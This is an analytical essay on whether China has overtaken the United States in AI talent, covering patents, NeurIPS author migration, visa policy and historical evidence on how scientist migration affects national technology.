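A patent is a legal right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention in the country that granted it. Patent offices granted 131,121 AI patents in 2024, about 34 times as many as in 2010. America's share peaked at 42.8 percent in 2015, and China's has since risen sharply to 74 percent. Countries have different standards for granting patents, so an office that accepts minor improvements will grant more patents for the same amount of invention.

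Later citations are a rough measure of a patent's importance. American patents received about 52 percent of these citations and Chinese patents about 30 percent. Stanford HAI also estimates that 44 percent of Chinese AI patents are still uncited ten years after publication, compared with 19 percent of American ones.

The citation figures are good evidence that the count of patents exaggerates China's lead, but weak evidence that the United States is still ahead. Comparing America's 52 percent of the citations with its 12 percent of the patents doesn't show that an American patent is worth many Chinese ones. The citations cover 15 years, in many of which the United States had a much larger share of patents than it has now, and older patents have had longer to collect citations. Home bias also affects patent citations. American filings often cite Chinese patents, but Chinese filings cite American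 ones far less, so America's lead in citations probably comes mostly from American filings. These tend to contain more citations anyway, because American law requires applicants to disclose the relevant earlier work they know about.

### From research to control

The counts leave little doubt that research capacity has shifted towards China. Studies that use different databases and different rules for sharing credit agree on the direction, and the shift is as clear in selective journals as in the total number of papers. It is largest in chemistry, materials and engineering, and smallest in medicine and biology. In AI, China publishes far more than the United States, but the two look nearly equal in top-level research, and the United States could well be ahead if the work its companies keep secret were included.

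This evidence supports the first premise, that large countries with good universities produce more leading science. It is much weaker support for the claim that science brings the technological lead. Zhang reports that Chinese industry has put less than 4 percent of the country's university research to use, a much lower share than in most industrial countries. She notes that while Chinese scientists celebrated their publications, Chinese firms still faced supply-chain chokepoints.

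None of these measures shows who controls a technology, because none records who can refuse it to whom. Publishing research makes it available to others, as Huawei's use of Arikan's work shows. Patents come closer to measuring control because they give a right to exclude others, but a Chinese patent does not stop an American company from using the invention in the United States. The speed of copying also matters. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, has examined how quickly China, the United States and the European Union replicate each other's breakthrough patents, reasoning that a country that copies quickly loses less by not being first.

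## Where AI researchers train, where they work and what moves them

Paper counts credit the country where an author works, not the one where they trained. This matters for the argument from population, because a large country gains little from producing scientists who spend their careers elsewhere. In AI, the best evidence on who stays comes from studies of NeurIPS, one of the field's most selective conferences. MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, traced the careers of researchers who had papers at the 2019 and 2022 conferences. After MacroPolo closed in 2025, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang studied that year's conference for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, using the same method and a much larger sample.

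The 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. Ma and Yang traced more than 10,000 of these authors, about 40 percent. They used researchers' self-reported career histories on OpenReview, the website that handles submissions, and checked their AI tools' output by hand, according to Stan (2026) in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*.

In the table, "Chinese-origin" means that a researcher earned a first degree in China. The 2019 column comes from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), and the rest comes from Ma and Yang.

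| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-origin | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Chinese-origin authors who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

Of the 2025 authors, 13 percent took their first degree in the United States, down from 20 percent in 2019. China now produces 4.4 times as many of these researchers as the United States, up from about 1.5 times in 2019, and it has 4.1 times as many people. By this measure the two countries now train leading AI researchers at about the same rate per person, which strongly supports the first premise in China's case. Huang's remark that half of the world's AI researchers come from China looks reasonable for this group, but his remark that half of them are in China does not.

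China's share of the workforce rose from 27.1 to 40.6 percent between 2022 and 2025, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. Training and retention contributed about equally. If China had trained as many researchers as it did but kept only 57 percent of them, its share would have risen by about 6 points. If it had kept 69 percent of an unchanged supply, the rise would have been between 5 and 6 points. (The last point or so comes from the two together.)

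However, retention decided which country came first. If China had still kept only 57 percent and the additional leavers had all gone to the United States, about 41 percent of the authors would now work in the United States and 34 percent in China, almost exactly the reverse of the real figures.

These shares are approximate. The 2019 sample had only 675 people, so a share near one half could be wrong by about 4 points either way. The 2025 sample is far larger, but it seems to consist of authors with full career histories on OpenReview, so it would still be biased if researchers in one country fill in their profiles more carefully. The starting point is also uncertain. Sheehan and Zhuang put the 2022 shares at 42 percent for the United States and 28 percent for China, which would mean the American share has since fallen by 8 points, not 12.

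China's share is lower in another count of the same conference. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites data from The Economist showing that half of the researchers presenting in 2025 began their careers in China, up from 29 percent in 2019. The rise is large whether the 2025 share was 50 or 57 percent.

The 2019 count also placed students at the university where they were studying, and Ma and Yang kept this method. Someone halfway through a doctorate in Beijing therefore probably counts as working in China, even though they may later leave.

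### What "30 to 1" means

Ma and Yang report that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and China a net loss of 1,729. These figures compare where people took their first degree with where they work now, so they don't measure moves made during that year. A researcher who left Shanghai for California in 2005 and stayed there is part of the American gain in 2025. The United States employs 34 percent of the sample of slightly over 10,000 and gave first degrees to 13 percent. The difference of 21 percentage points is roughly 2,100 people, which confirms that the gain was calculated this way.

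The same applies to the study's most quoted figure, that one American-origin researcher works in China for every 30 Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) turned this into a count of moves between the two countries, in which only one researcher "made the reverse move" for every 30 Chinese researchers in America.

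That reading hides the people Washington worries about most. A student who takes a first degree in Beijing, earns a doctorate at Stanford and then joins a company in Shenzhen has moved from the United States to China. But the ratio excludes this person, and the retention figures count him or her as someone China kept. A ratio of 30 to 1 is therefore compatible with many researchers returning to China.

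The ratio was 46 to 1 in 2022, but the change may mean little because so few American-origin researchers work in China. Fewer than a third of the Chinese-origin researchers in the 2025 sample, or about 1,800 people, work outside China. Even if all of them were in the United States, the ratio would imply only about 60 American-origin researchers in China. The 2022 sample was much smaller, so the number then must have been tiny.

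The United States became more dependent on Chinese researchers between 2022 and 2025, even though a larger proportion of them stayed in China. The Chinese-origin share of researchers working in the United States rose by 4 points. This was possible because China's output grew so fast. Chinese-origin researchers outside China fell only from about 20 to 18 percent of all authors, while all researchers working in the United States fell from 46 to 34 percent.

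### Researchers who do not publish

Conference counts leave out researchers who have stopped publishing. Google was the leading institution in the 2022 count, but by 2025 Peking University and Tsinghua University were first and second, and KAIST in South Korea was third. Google may have fallen behind because it publishes less, not because it employs fewer good researchers. Such secrecy could be enough to change the ranking of countries. China's lead of 6.4 percentage points amounts to about 1,600 people if it holds for all 25,677 authors. If American companies employ at least 1,600 more researchers of this standard who don't publish than Chinese companies do, the United States is level or ahead. That is plausible because the leading American AI companies have thousands of technical staff between them, though many are engineers who wouldn't write conference papers anyway.

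Counting the hidden researchers would not make the United States look less dependent on foreigners. When Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, he named 11 recruits. All were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to Metz and Tan's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*. New staff in Meta's AI division hear a joke that they need to know two languages, the company's own programming language and Mandarin. The lab's recruits suggest that secretive laboratories draw on the same pool of foreign talent as the rest of American AI, although 11 star researchers are not a representative sample of any company.

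Broader counts give China a bigger lead. *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reported a count that put China's AI research workforce at 52,000 in 2024, up from fewer than 10,000 in 2015. Data from the company Digital Science, which City AM also cites, show more active AI researchers in China than in the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe combined. These totals include many people who will never have a paper at NeurIPS, so they are a better guide to the size of China's research workforce than to its best members.

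### Those who stayed and those who went back

Sheehan and Zhuang went back to the 2019 sample to find out whether Chinese researchers were leaving America. It included 100 Chinese-origin researchers then at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were finishing doctorates or in junior research posts.

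The six years included a pandemic, long delays in renewing visas, and a series of prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which failed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent felt racially profiled by the American government. The fact that 87 percent stayed through all this is good evidence that established researchers do not leave easily.

A headcount understates the influence of the ten who went to China, because it gives each of them the same weight as the least productive of the 87. Two of the ten founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his first degree at Tsinghua and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. In 2023 he returned to China and started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

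This group also excludes people who never came. Sheehan and Zhuang found that the United States was keeping its Chinese researchers but seemed to be attracting a smaller share of new ones, and Ma and Yang's later figures support this finding. If that continues, the American workforce will change slowly at first, since people who arrived in 2015 may work until 2050.

DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind a well-known series of open-weight models, is an example of a laboratory staffed from the new supply of researchers. In an update for the Hoover Institution (2026), Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart traced the 356 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. They found affiliations for 271, of whom 145, or 53.5 percent, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Depending on how many of the other 85 had done the same, the share among all 356 could be anywhere from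 41 to 65 percent.

Foreign experience was more common among the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, only ten of whom had known careers entirely in China. Eighty of the 356 had held an American affiliation at some point, and they averaged 4,108 citations, the most of any group in the study. Most of them now work in China.

Johnston and Zegart conclude that the United States has two problems: American institutions train people who then leave, and China trains frontier researchers who never needed America. The evidence for the second problem is much better. About 70 percent of the internationally mobile researchers ended up in China, but the sample consists of people who worked on a Chinese company's papers, so most of them would be expected to live there, just as a sample drawn from Google's papers would include almost nobody who had gone home.

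The length of their stays also weakens the case that America trained and then lost them. Only 13 had spent five or more years in the United States, about the time a doctorate takes there. Many of the other 67 with American affiliations were probably visitors, interns or students on shorter courses. Johnston and Zegart found that a longer stay did not predict whether someone remained, but 13 people are too few to establish that.

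The 87 percent who stayed in America and the 70 percent who ended up in China come from different groups, so the figures do not conflict. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people who already had American posts, while Johnston and Zegart started with people whom a Chinese company had recruited. The DeepSeek study does show that China can staff a leading AI laboratory largely with people trained in China. That was much harder to believe in 2019, when most Chinese-origin authors at NeurIPS were in the United States.

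### The reported 89 percent fall

The net flow of AI researchers and developers into the United States, meaning arrivals minus departures, fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's 2026 report. One of the report's highlights is misleading because it presents the decline in net flow as a decline in arrivals, stating that the number moving to the country has dropped by 89 percent since 2017 and by 80 percent in the last year alone.

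A country's net gain of researchers can fall sharply even when arrivals fall only slightly. Suppose 1,000 researchers enter a country in one year and 700 leave, for a net gain of 300. If 900 enter the next year and 870 leave, the net gain falls by 90 percent, to 30, although arrivals fall by only 10 percent. Most of the drop comes from more researchers leaving, which calls for different remedies than a failure to attract researchers.

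The data also come from Zeki, a firm that identifies AI talent outside China, so they are a poor guide to movement between China and the United States, the movement that matters most for this argument. A fall in the net flow from India, Canada and Europe would still be bad for American laboratories, but it would not show that Chinese researchers had stopped coming.

The figures are twelve-month rolling averages, almost certainly of monthly flows, because multiplying any country's 2025 figure by 12 gives a whole number. That would make the American net gain about 312 people in 2025, compared with roughly 3,900 at the 2022 peak. Zeki's data included 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States. Migration has gone from adding almost 2 percent a year to that pool to adding practically nothing, but it has not begun to shrink it.

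### India and the smaller countries

India is the best test of whether a large population is enough by itself. It has about as many people as China, and Zeki counts 50,460 AI authors and inventors there. Outside China, only the United States has more. India also had the largest net outflow in the data, at 16.9 people a month, or about 200 in 2025. That is only 0.4 percent of the Indian total, but it adds to many years of earlier departures.

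The losses are more visible at the top of the field. In 2019, 11 percent of the NeurIPS authors working in the United States had earned their undergraduate degrees in India. This group made up about 6 percent of all NeurIPS authors that year. India's share of authors fell by 2 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, and no Indian institution was in the top 30 in either year. Young Indian researchers who want to work at the best laboratories usually have to go abroad, even though the wait for an American green card can exceed a century.

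ThePrint's *India leads in AI talent, but also brain drain & anxiety* (2026) suggests that Indians are beginning to stay at home because the United States has become less accessible. It bases this claim partly on the 89 percent figure, which cannot support it. The article also reports that Indian workers list AI skills on LinkedIn at three times the global average. Those skills should help Indian firms use AI, but they do not make a research workforce. To follow China, India would have to build laboratories that its best graduates would choose over American ones.

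Some much smaller countries do better than India. South Korea keeps 77 percent of the leading AI researchers it produces, a higher share than China, and KAIST rose 12 places in three years. Two universities in Singapore, a city of about 6 million people, are now in the top 20. Europe keeps 60 percent, and both Oxford and ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university, have dropped out of the top 30. The United States keeps 89 percent, which is easier for a country where most researchers from elsewhere would like to work.

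### What American visa rules have done

Ma and Yang give two likely reasons why more Chinese researchers now stay at home. China's AI industry offers them good jobs, and American visa rules make it harder to leave. The main rule dates from June 2020, when President Trump suspended the entry of some Chinese graduate students and researchers, mainly those the US government linked to institutions supporting the Chinese military.

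The timing is consistent with the restrictions having kept more researchers in China. The share of Chinese-origin authors working there rose by 20 percentage points between 2019 and 2022, and by another 12 over the next three years. But the pandemic began in the same year as the restrictions. The United States barred travellers from China in February 2020, China closed its own borders in March, and in late 2025 daily flights between the two countries were still below 30 percent of their pre-pandemic level. Chinese AI companies were also growing fast. Nobody has yet measured how much the restrictions, the pandemic and the growth of these companies each contributed, and simply comparing retention before and after 2020 cannot separate their effects.

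The share of Indian talent working in the United States also fell, according to Ma and Yang, although the 2020 order did not apply to Indians. Something other than restrictions on China was therefore affecting recruitment, though the order may still have added to the fall among Chinese students.

The H-1B visa, which lets American employers hire foreigners for skilled jobs, normally for up to six years, has received more attention. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas by proclamation. Twenty states sued, and Judge Leo Sorokin ruled in their favour in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026). Raymond (2026) reported for Reuters that an appeals court refused in July to suspend his order.

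In August the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed a new charge of $103,265, this time to recover the costs of running the immigration system. In September Trump extended the original order for a year, according to Reuters' *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026). At the end of that month the courts were still blocking the first fee and the second was still a proposal.

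The new fee would probably affect AI research less than its size suggests. It would apply only to visas under the annual cap of about 85,000. Universities and some nonprofit and government research organisations are outside the cap and would not pay, according to Xinhua (2026). Spread over six years, the charge comes to about $17,000 a year. A large laboratory would pay that for a researcher it badly wanted, but a new company with little money might not.

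Meta received approval for about 6,300 H-1B visas in 2025. The fee would have cost the company about $650 million if every one had been a new visa under the cap, but many were probably renewals, so the actual cost would be lower.

The clearest reported effect of the fee so far has been on large IT outsourcing firms, whose registrations fell by 92 percent, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026). Those firms employ many people on ordinary salaries, so a $100,000 fee can make a hire unprofitable. Their response is weak evidence of how a laboratory would act when hiring a leading AI researcher.

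The fee also applies too late to explain the Chinese figures. Most Chinese researchers who have trained in America stay, and the loss occurs earlier, when students decide where to take a doctorate. Student visa rules affect that decision directly, while a work visa fee affects it only if students avoid American universities because they doubt they could get a job afterwards. The fear of being shut out may matter as much as the rules. Many Chinese researchers told Metz and Tan that they hesitate to leave the United States even for a visit, in case officials refuse to let them back in.

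Hostility at work can drive people away without any change in the law. Yao Shunyu left Anthropic in 2025, partly because its executives had publicly called China a serious security threat, but he stayed in American AI by joining Google. KrASIA reported that another researcher of the same name left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent. American companies have reason to be cautious about secrets, but Matt Sheehan, who worked on both the Paulson Institute's 2020 study of this group and Carnegie's 2025 follow-up, thinks the benefits of employing Chinese researchers far outweigh the risk of espionage.

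### What China has done

China began national programmes to recruit scientists from abroad in 2006. It launched the best known of these, the Thousand Talents Program, in 2008 and added a version for younger researchers in 2011. In chemistry, physics and the life sciences, the number of ethnically Chinese scientists moving to China from posts abroad rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, according to SCCEI. Nearly 10,000 returned over that period, more than half of them from the United States.

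That is a 45-fold increase, but the inclination to return grew much less. In the early 2000s, more than 90 percent of Chinese citizens with American doctorates in science and engineering were still in the United States five years after graduating. For more recent graduates the figure is about 83 percent, so the share who leave has roughly doubled. The two measures cover different groups, but they suggest that the number of returnees grew largely because many more Chinese scientists were abroad.

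The programmes may have helped, especially in chemistry, where the strongest scientists became noticeably more likely to return than weaker ones. But Chinese laboratories and salaries were improving over the same years, and these figures do not show how many returnees would have come back without a programme.

In AI, companies probably do more than the government to bring people back to China. Ma described China's AI industry as "formidable" and named DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). Stan reports that Chinese AI and chip firms are using shares to retain engineers. Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou have gone to NeurIPS to recruit returnees. Researchers who want to work on the most advanced models now have several choices in China, whereas ten years ago they had few outside the United States.

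China has had much less success recruiting people with no ties to the country. The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that over the past two years the government has introduced a visa for scientists, the K visa, and offered large research grants. The K visa began only in October 2025, after researchers had submitted their papers for that year's NeurIPS, so Ma and Yang's figures cannot show whether it works, but they do show how far China has to go. Chinese-origin researchers who work in China make up about 39 percent of the sample, and all researchers who work in China make up about 41 percent. Only about 3 percent of China's leading AI researchers took their first degree in another country, and some of those will be Chinese citizens who studied abroad. About two-thirds of leading AI researchers in the United States took their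 first degree in another country.

Lee Kuan Yew predicted that China would struggle to attract foreigners, and in AI he has so far been right. The shortage matters less than he expected, because China now has the largest group of leading researchers without them. But China is more vulnerable if its own graduates start to leave again, because it has few foreigners to replace them.

The press has also reported that China restricts foreign travel by staff at some AI companies. These limits could stop researchers from leaving and might protect company secrets. But a Chinese researcher in California who expects to lose the freedom to travel has another reason not to return.

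## What happens to a country's technology when scientists arrive or leave

The third premise is that having more scientific talent gives a country the technological lead. Countries with many good scientists do tend to have advanced technology, but the scientists may not be the cause. Rich countries can afford both, and good laboratories and successful firms attract scientists. People who emigrate also tend to be unusually able and ambitious, so when an Indian engineer moves to California and does well, it is hard to tell how much of the success is due to the engineer's ability and how much to working in California.

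Economists therefore look for cases in which scientists moved for reasons unrelated to research. The best cases come from Nazi Germany and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

### The dismissals in Nazi Germany

In April 1933, just over two months after taking power, the Nazi government passed a law that removed Jews and political opponents from the civil service, to which most professors belonged. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) counts 41 dismissals among Germany's 224 university mathematicians by the end of 1934. Those dismissed made up 18 percent of the group, but in the years before 1933 they had written 31 percent of its papers in leading journals, or 47 percent when the papers are weighted by citations.

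The losses were uneven. Göttingen, which had one of the best mathematics departments in the world, lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians, while many departments lost nobody because they employed no Jews or known opponents of the regime. Waldinger could therefore compare departments that suddenly got worse with others that did not.

Fabian Waldinger followed 690 people who earned doctorates in mathematics at German universities between 1923 and 1938, and measured the quality of each department by its professors' citations. He found that a rise in quality of one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) increased a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a leading journal by 13 percentage points and of becoming a full professor by 10 points. Those are large effects, since only 24 percent of the students published in a leading journal and 19 percent became full professors.

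In *Peer effects in science* (2012), Waldinger studied the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their jobs. He found no evidence that losing colleagues in their own department, even outstanding ones, made them less productive. In a 2009 version of the study, however, he found that losing a co-author of average quality cut a scientist's output by about 13 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry, but only if the two had published together in the previous four years. Many of these co-authors worked at other universities.

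Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared how Nazi Germany's dismissals of scientists and the Allied bombing of university buildings affected science departments. Losing 10 percent of its scientists initially lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10 percent of its buildings lowered it by 0.05. Departments that lost buildings recovered, but the decline from losing scientists lasted.

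The findings on colleagues and on departments are compatible because a department can produce less even when each remaining scientist produces as much as before. Suppose ten chemists each write two papers a year, and the government dismisses two of them. If the other eight still write two papers each, the department's output falls from 20 papers a year to 16.

That explains the immediate fall, but good replacements would have made it temporary. According to a summary of his work that Waldinger wrote with two co-authors, the decline lasted because the departments hired weaker people afterwards. The results for students suggest it also lasted because the departments trained fewer good successors.

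For university science in this period, then, people mattered more than buildings. That may not apply to research that needs very expensive equipment, since a particle accelerator is much harder to replace than a lecture hall. The results also don't show that the dismissals caused Germany to lose its place as the leading scientific country. In the 2009 version, Waldinger cited work by the economist Bruce Weinberg as evidence that the dismissals contributed only mildly to the shift of leadership from Germany to the United States.

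Ganguli and Waldinger, in *War and Science in Ukraine*, found that the output of Ukrainian scientists had fallen by about 10 percent since the Russian invasion. About 5 percent of the most prolific scientists were publishing from foreign institutions, and 22 percent of the top universities had suffered physical damage. If Germany is a guide, the departures will do more lasting harm than the physical damage, unless the scientists return after the war.

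### German chemists in the United States

The studies of Germany measure papers and careers, while *German Jewish émigrés and US invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) examines the émigrés' effect on technology in the United States. It focuses on chemistry because chemists patent most of their important inventions. Of 93 chemists whom German and Austrian universities dismissed, 26 later worked in the United States.

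"German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention" compares patenting across 166 classes of American patents in which German or Austrian academic chemists had been active. Émigrés to the United States had patented in 60 of these classes, and only other German and Austrian chemists had patented in the remaining 106. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose 31 percent in the émigrés' fields relative to the others.

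The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway, so Moser and colleagues made a second estimate from the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when nobody could have been planning for an American career. This estimate showed a larger increase, of 71 percent. They think the first figure is too low because anti-Semitism kept some émigrés out of the most promising work. The chemical company DuPont, for example, rejected the eminent biochemist Carl Neuberg because he "looked" too Jewish.

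Both figures are surprisingly large for 26 people, only 13 of whom ever took out an American patent. The increase came mainly from American inventors who were new to these fields, most of whom had not previously patented in any of the 166 classes. Inventors already working in the fields did not become more productive. So the émigrés seem to have mattered mostly because others followed them into these fields. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because the estimate fell noticeably when the economists allowed for trends that began in each field before 1933.

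### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

The arrival of Soviet mathematicians after 1991 had a less favourable result. Soviet and American mathematicians had worked largely apart for decades and specialised in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper on the subject, but only 0.06 papers on statistics for every American one. When the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,050 of them emigrated, 336 of them to the United States.

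Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, compared American mathematicians whose work overlapped heavily with Soviet specialities with those whose work did not. They used each group's earlier record to predict how much it would publish from 1992 to 1999. The quarter with the most overlap was predicted to publish 5,062 papers a year but published 4,015. Some moved to lower-ranked universities and some stopped publishing.

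The newcomers were excellent, publishing on average 20 more papers each than the Americans between 1992 and 2008. But in the 1990s their 371 papers a year did not quite make up for the shortfall in the Americans' output. Together the two groups published 9,246 papers a year, fewer than the 9,482 predicted for the Americans alone.

The probable reason is that the number of jobs hardly changed. Mathematics departments that awarded doctorates had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later, so a Soviet mathematician who got a post usually got one that an American would otherwise have had. The chemists moved to a country with a large and growing chemical industry, where they could find work without taking anyone else's job.

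The evidence for displacement is weaker over the longer period to 2008. Combined output was 284 papers a year above the prediction, with a margin of error of about 330 either way. The émigrés wrote 433 papers a year in that period, so the figures are compatible with anything from no overall displacement to displacement that cancelled the whole gain.

The count also covers only Americans who had published before 1990, so it would miss any young people the émigrés drew into mathematics. That omission could matter, because newcomers produced most of the gain in chemistry. Borjas and Doran partly answer this objection by comparing students. Students of the émigrés did better than other students at the same universities, but students of Americans in Soviet-style fields did worse, and the losses outweighed the gains.

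### The idea production function

Growth economists describe the relationship between researchers and discoveries with an *idea production function*:

**new ideas = δ · S^λ · A^φ**

*New ideas* means the ideas added in a year. S is the number of researchers, and A is the stock of existing ideas. δ (delta) is the general productivity of research, which covers all other factors, such as equipment and organisation.

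λ (lambda) determines how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If it is between 0 and 1, returns diminish, because researchers duplicate each other's work or compete for the same resources, as the mathematicians did.

φ (phi) determines how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is positive, earlier ideas make new ones easier to find, as when a better microscope speeds up biology. If φ is negative, earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

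With λ at 0.5, twice as many researchers produce about 1.41 times as many ideas (the square root of 2), and it takes four times as many researchers to double the ideas. Nobody knows the value of λ. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates from 0.10 to 0.85, most of them below 0.5. The table shows the factor by which a country's output of ideas would rise if it had more researchers and nothing else changed. The middle row uses 4.1, the ratio of China's population to that of the United States.

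| Researchers multiplied by | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.41 | 1.80 |
| 4.1 | 1.33 | 2.02 | 3.32 |
| 10 | 1.58 | 3.16 | 7.08 |

The cube root in the growth forecasts for China and India also follows from this function. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, δ · S^λ / A^(1−φ). For that rate to stay steady while the number of researchers, S, grows, A^(1−φ) must rise as fast as S^λ. In the long run, the stock of ideas, A, is therefore proportional to S raised to the power λ/(1−φ). If λ is 0.5 and φ is −0.5, that power is one-third.

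When two countries are compared, however, A may cancel out, as it does if their researchers read the same journals and so draw on the same stock of ideas. The country with more researchers then leads by the ratio of researchers raised to the power λ, unless its rival has a higher δ. Richard Freeman guesses that numbers may eventually dominate organisation, which in this model means that differences in S would outweigh differences in δ. With λ at 0.5, the firm with 1,000 engineers in his example could match its rival's 2,000 if its engineers were 41 percent more productive for other reasons, such as better management or equipment.

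During the First World War and the boycott of German and allied scientists that followed it, researchers on each side lost touch with the other side's recent work. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* that this loss of contact reduced both basic science and its use in new technology. A country may therefore get less from its scientists than their number suggests if it or its rivals isolate them.

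The larger country can still win a race despite diminishing returns. Suppose one team needs ten years to solve a problem. If research speed grows with the square root of team size (λ = 0.5), a team twice as large would need about seven. A three-year lead could decide a war, though it would matter much less if the slower country could copy the result within a year.

The main weakness of the function is that its inputs are hard to measure. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives the example of computer chess. The relevant researchers could be the few people who write the best chess programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs, and a new field will seem to grow much faster on the narrow count. The paper also reports that the data often cannot rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing. That is more plausibly a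 result of poor data than a fact about research. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pools many earlier estimates, and Erdil and colleagues take its results as evidence of fairly strong diminishing returns.

A simple headcount also treats all researchers as equal, which greatly understates Germany's loss. With λ at 0.5, losing 18 percent of its mathematicians would reduce new ideas by about 10 percent. If S instead weights mathematicians by their citations, Germany lost 47 percent of its talent, which would reduce new ideas by 27 percent.

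### Émigrés and the atomic bomb

Moser and colleagues name five émigrés (Leo Szilard, Eugene Wigner, Edward Teller, John von Neumann and Hans Bethe) as the core of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. The researchers could not measure these physicists' contributions because much of the work was secret and few of the results became patents, so the evidence has to come from historical accounts.

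The émigrés mattered most at the beginning. Szilard, a Hungarian who fled Berlin in 1933, thought of the nuclear chain reaction that year. In 1939 he helped write Albert Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees working in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only about a kilogram of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. Earlier estimates had been for tons of ordinary uranium. Their figure was much too low, but they were right that an aircraft could carry such a weapon. Their memorandum led to a British report in 1941, which helped persuade Vannevar Bush and other American officials to begin a full-scale effort.

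Émigrés also did much of the later work. Enrico Fermi, who had left Italy after it passed racial laws that threatened his Jewish wife, led the team that built the first reactor. Wigner led the design of the larger reactors that produced plutonium, and Bethe ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. Some émigrés had come before Hitler took power, including Wigner and von Neumann, whom Princeton recruited in 1930. The project also had first-rate Americans, including Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, and Ernest Lawrence, who developed one of the methods of separating uranium. The United States would probably have built a bomb without the émigrés, but quite possibly not before the war ended.

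The Manhattan Project was mostly an industrial effort. It cost about $2 billion and employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Los Alamos accounted for only about 4 percent of the spending, while more than four-fifths went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, where huge plants produced the uranium-235 and the plutonium. Copper was so scarce that engineers at Oak Ridge borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the US Treasury to make magnet coils. Britain had Frisch and Peierls and an early start, but it could not spare factories on that scale during the war. It sent its scientists to join the Americans, who shut it out of the work after the war.

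Germany failed to build an atomic bomb even though it still had many able physicists and chemists. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Berlin in 1938 that uranium atoms could split, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, became the leading figure in the German uranium programme. In February 1942 a German army report estimated that a bomb would need between 10 and 100 kilograms of explosive material, which was about right. But the army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and it gave up control of the programme. When Heisenberg met the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that June, he asked for only modest support. By most estimates, Germany spent about a thousandth of what the United States did, and by the end of the war it had not built a working reactor.

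Germany's failure to use graphite in its reactors may again reflect a shortage of money rather than the loss of talent. In 1941 the physicist Walther Bothe measured how graphite affects neutrons and concluded that it would not work in a reactor, probably because his graphite was impure. In the United States, Szilard had suspected that traces of boron were the problem and had pressed manufacturers for a purer product, which Fermi's reactor used. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, also identified the boron problem, but the army seems to have decided that purifying enough graphite would cost too much. The Germans relied on heavy water from Norway instead, and saboteurs and bombers cut off the supply.

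Heisenberg later suggested that he and his colleagues had been glad not to have to build a bomb, and historians still argue about his motives. But even if every dismissed physicist had stayed and cooperated, Germany would have had to build a uranium enrichment complex like Oak Ridge within range of Allied bombers. The dismissals therefore help explain why the United States had a bomb by 1945 much more than they explain why Germany did not.

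### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen's case shows what one returning scientist can do for a country that has few like him. He came to the United States from China in 1935, earned his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which later built many of America's space probes. In 1950 the American government accused him of having been a Communist and withdrew his security clearance, and he decided to return to China. Officials began deportation proceedings but also stopped him from leaving for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. They let him go in 1955, during talks about Americans held in China. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who had opposed his departure, thought he was worth several army divisions.

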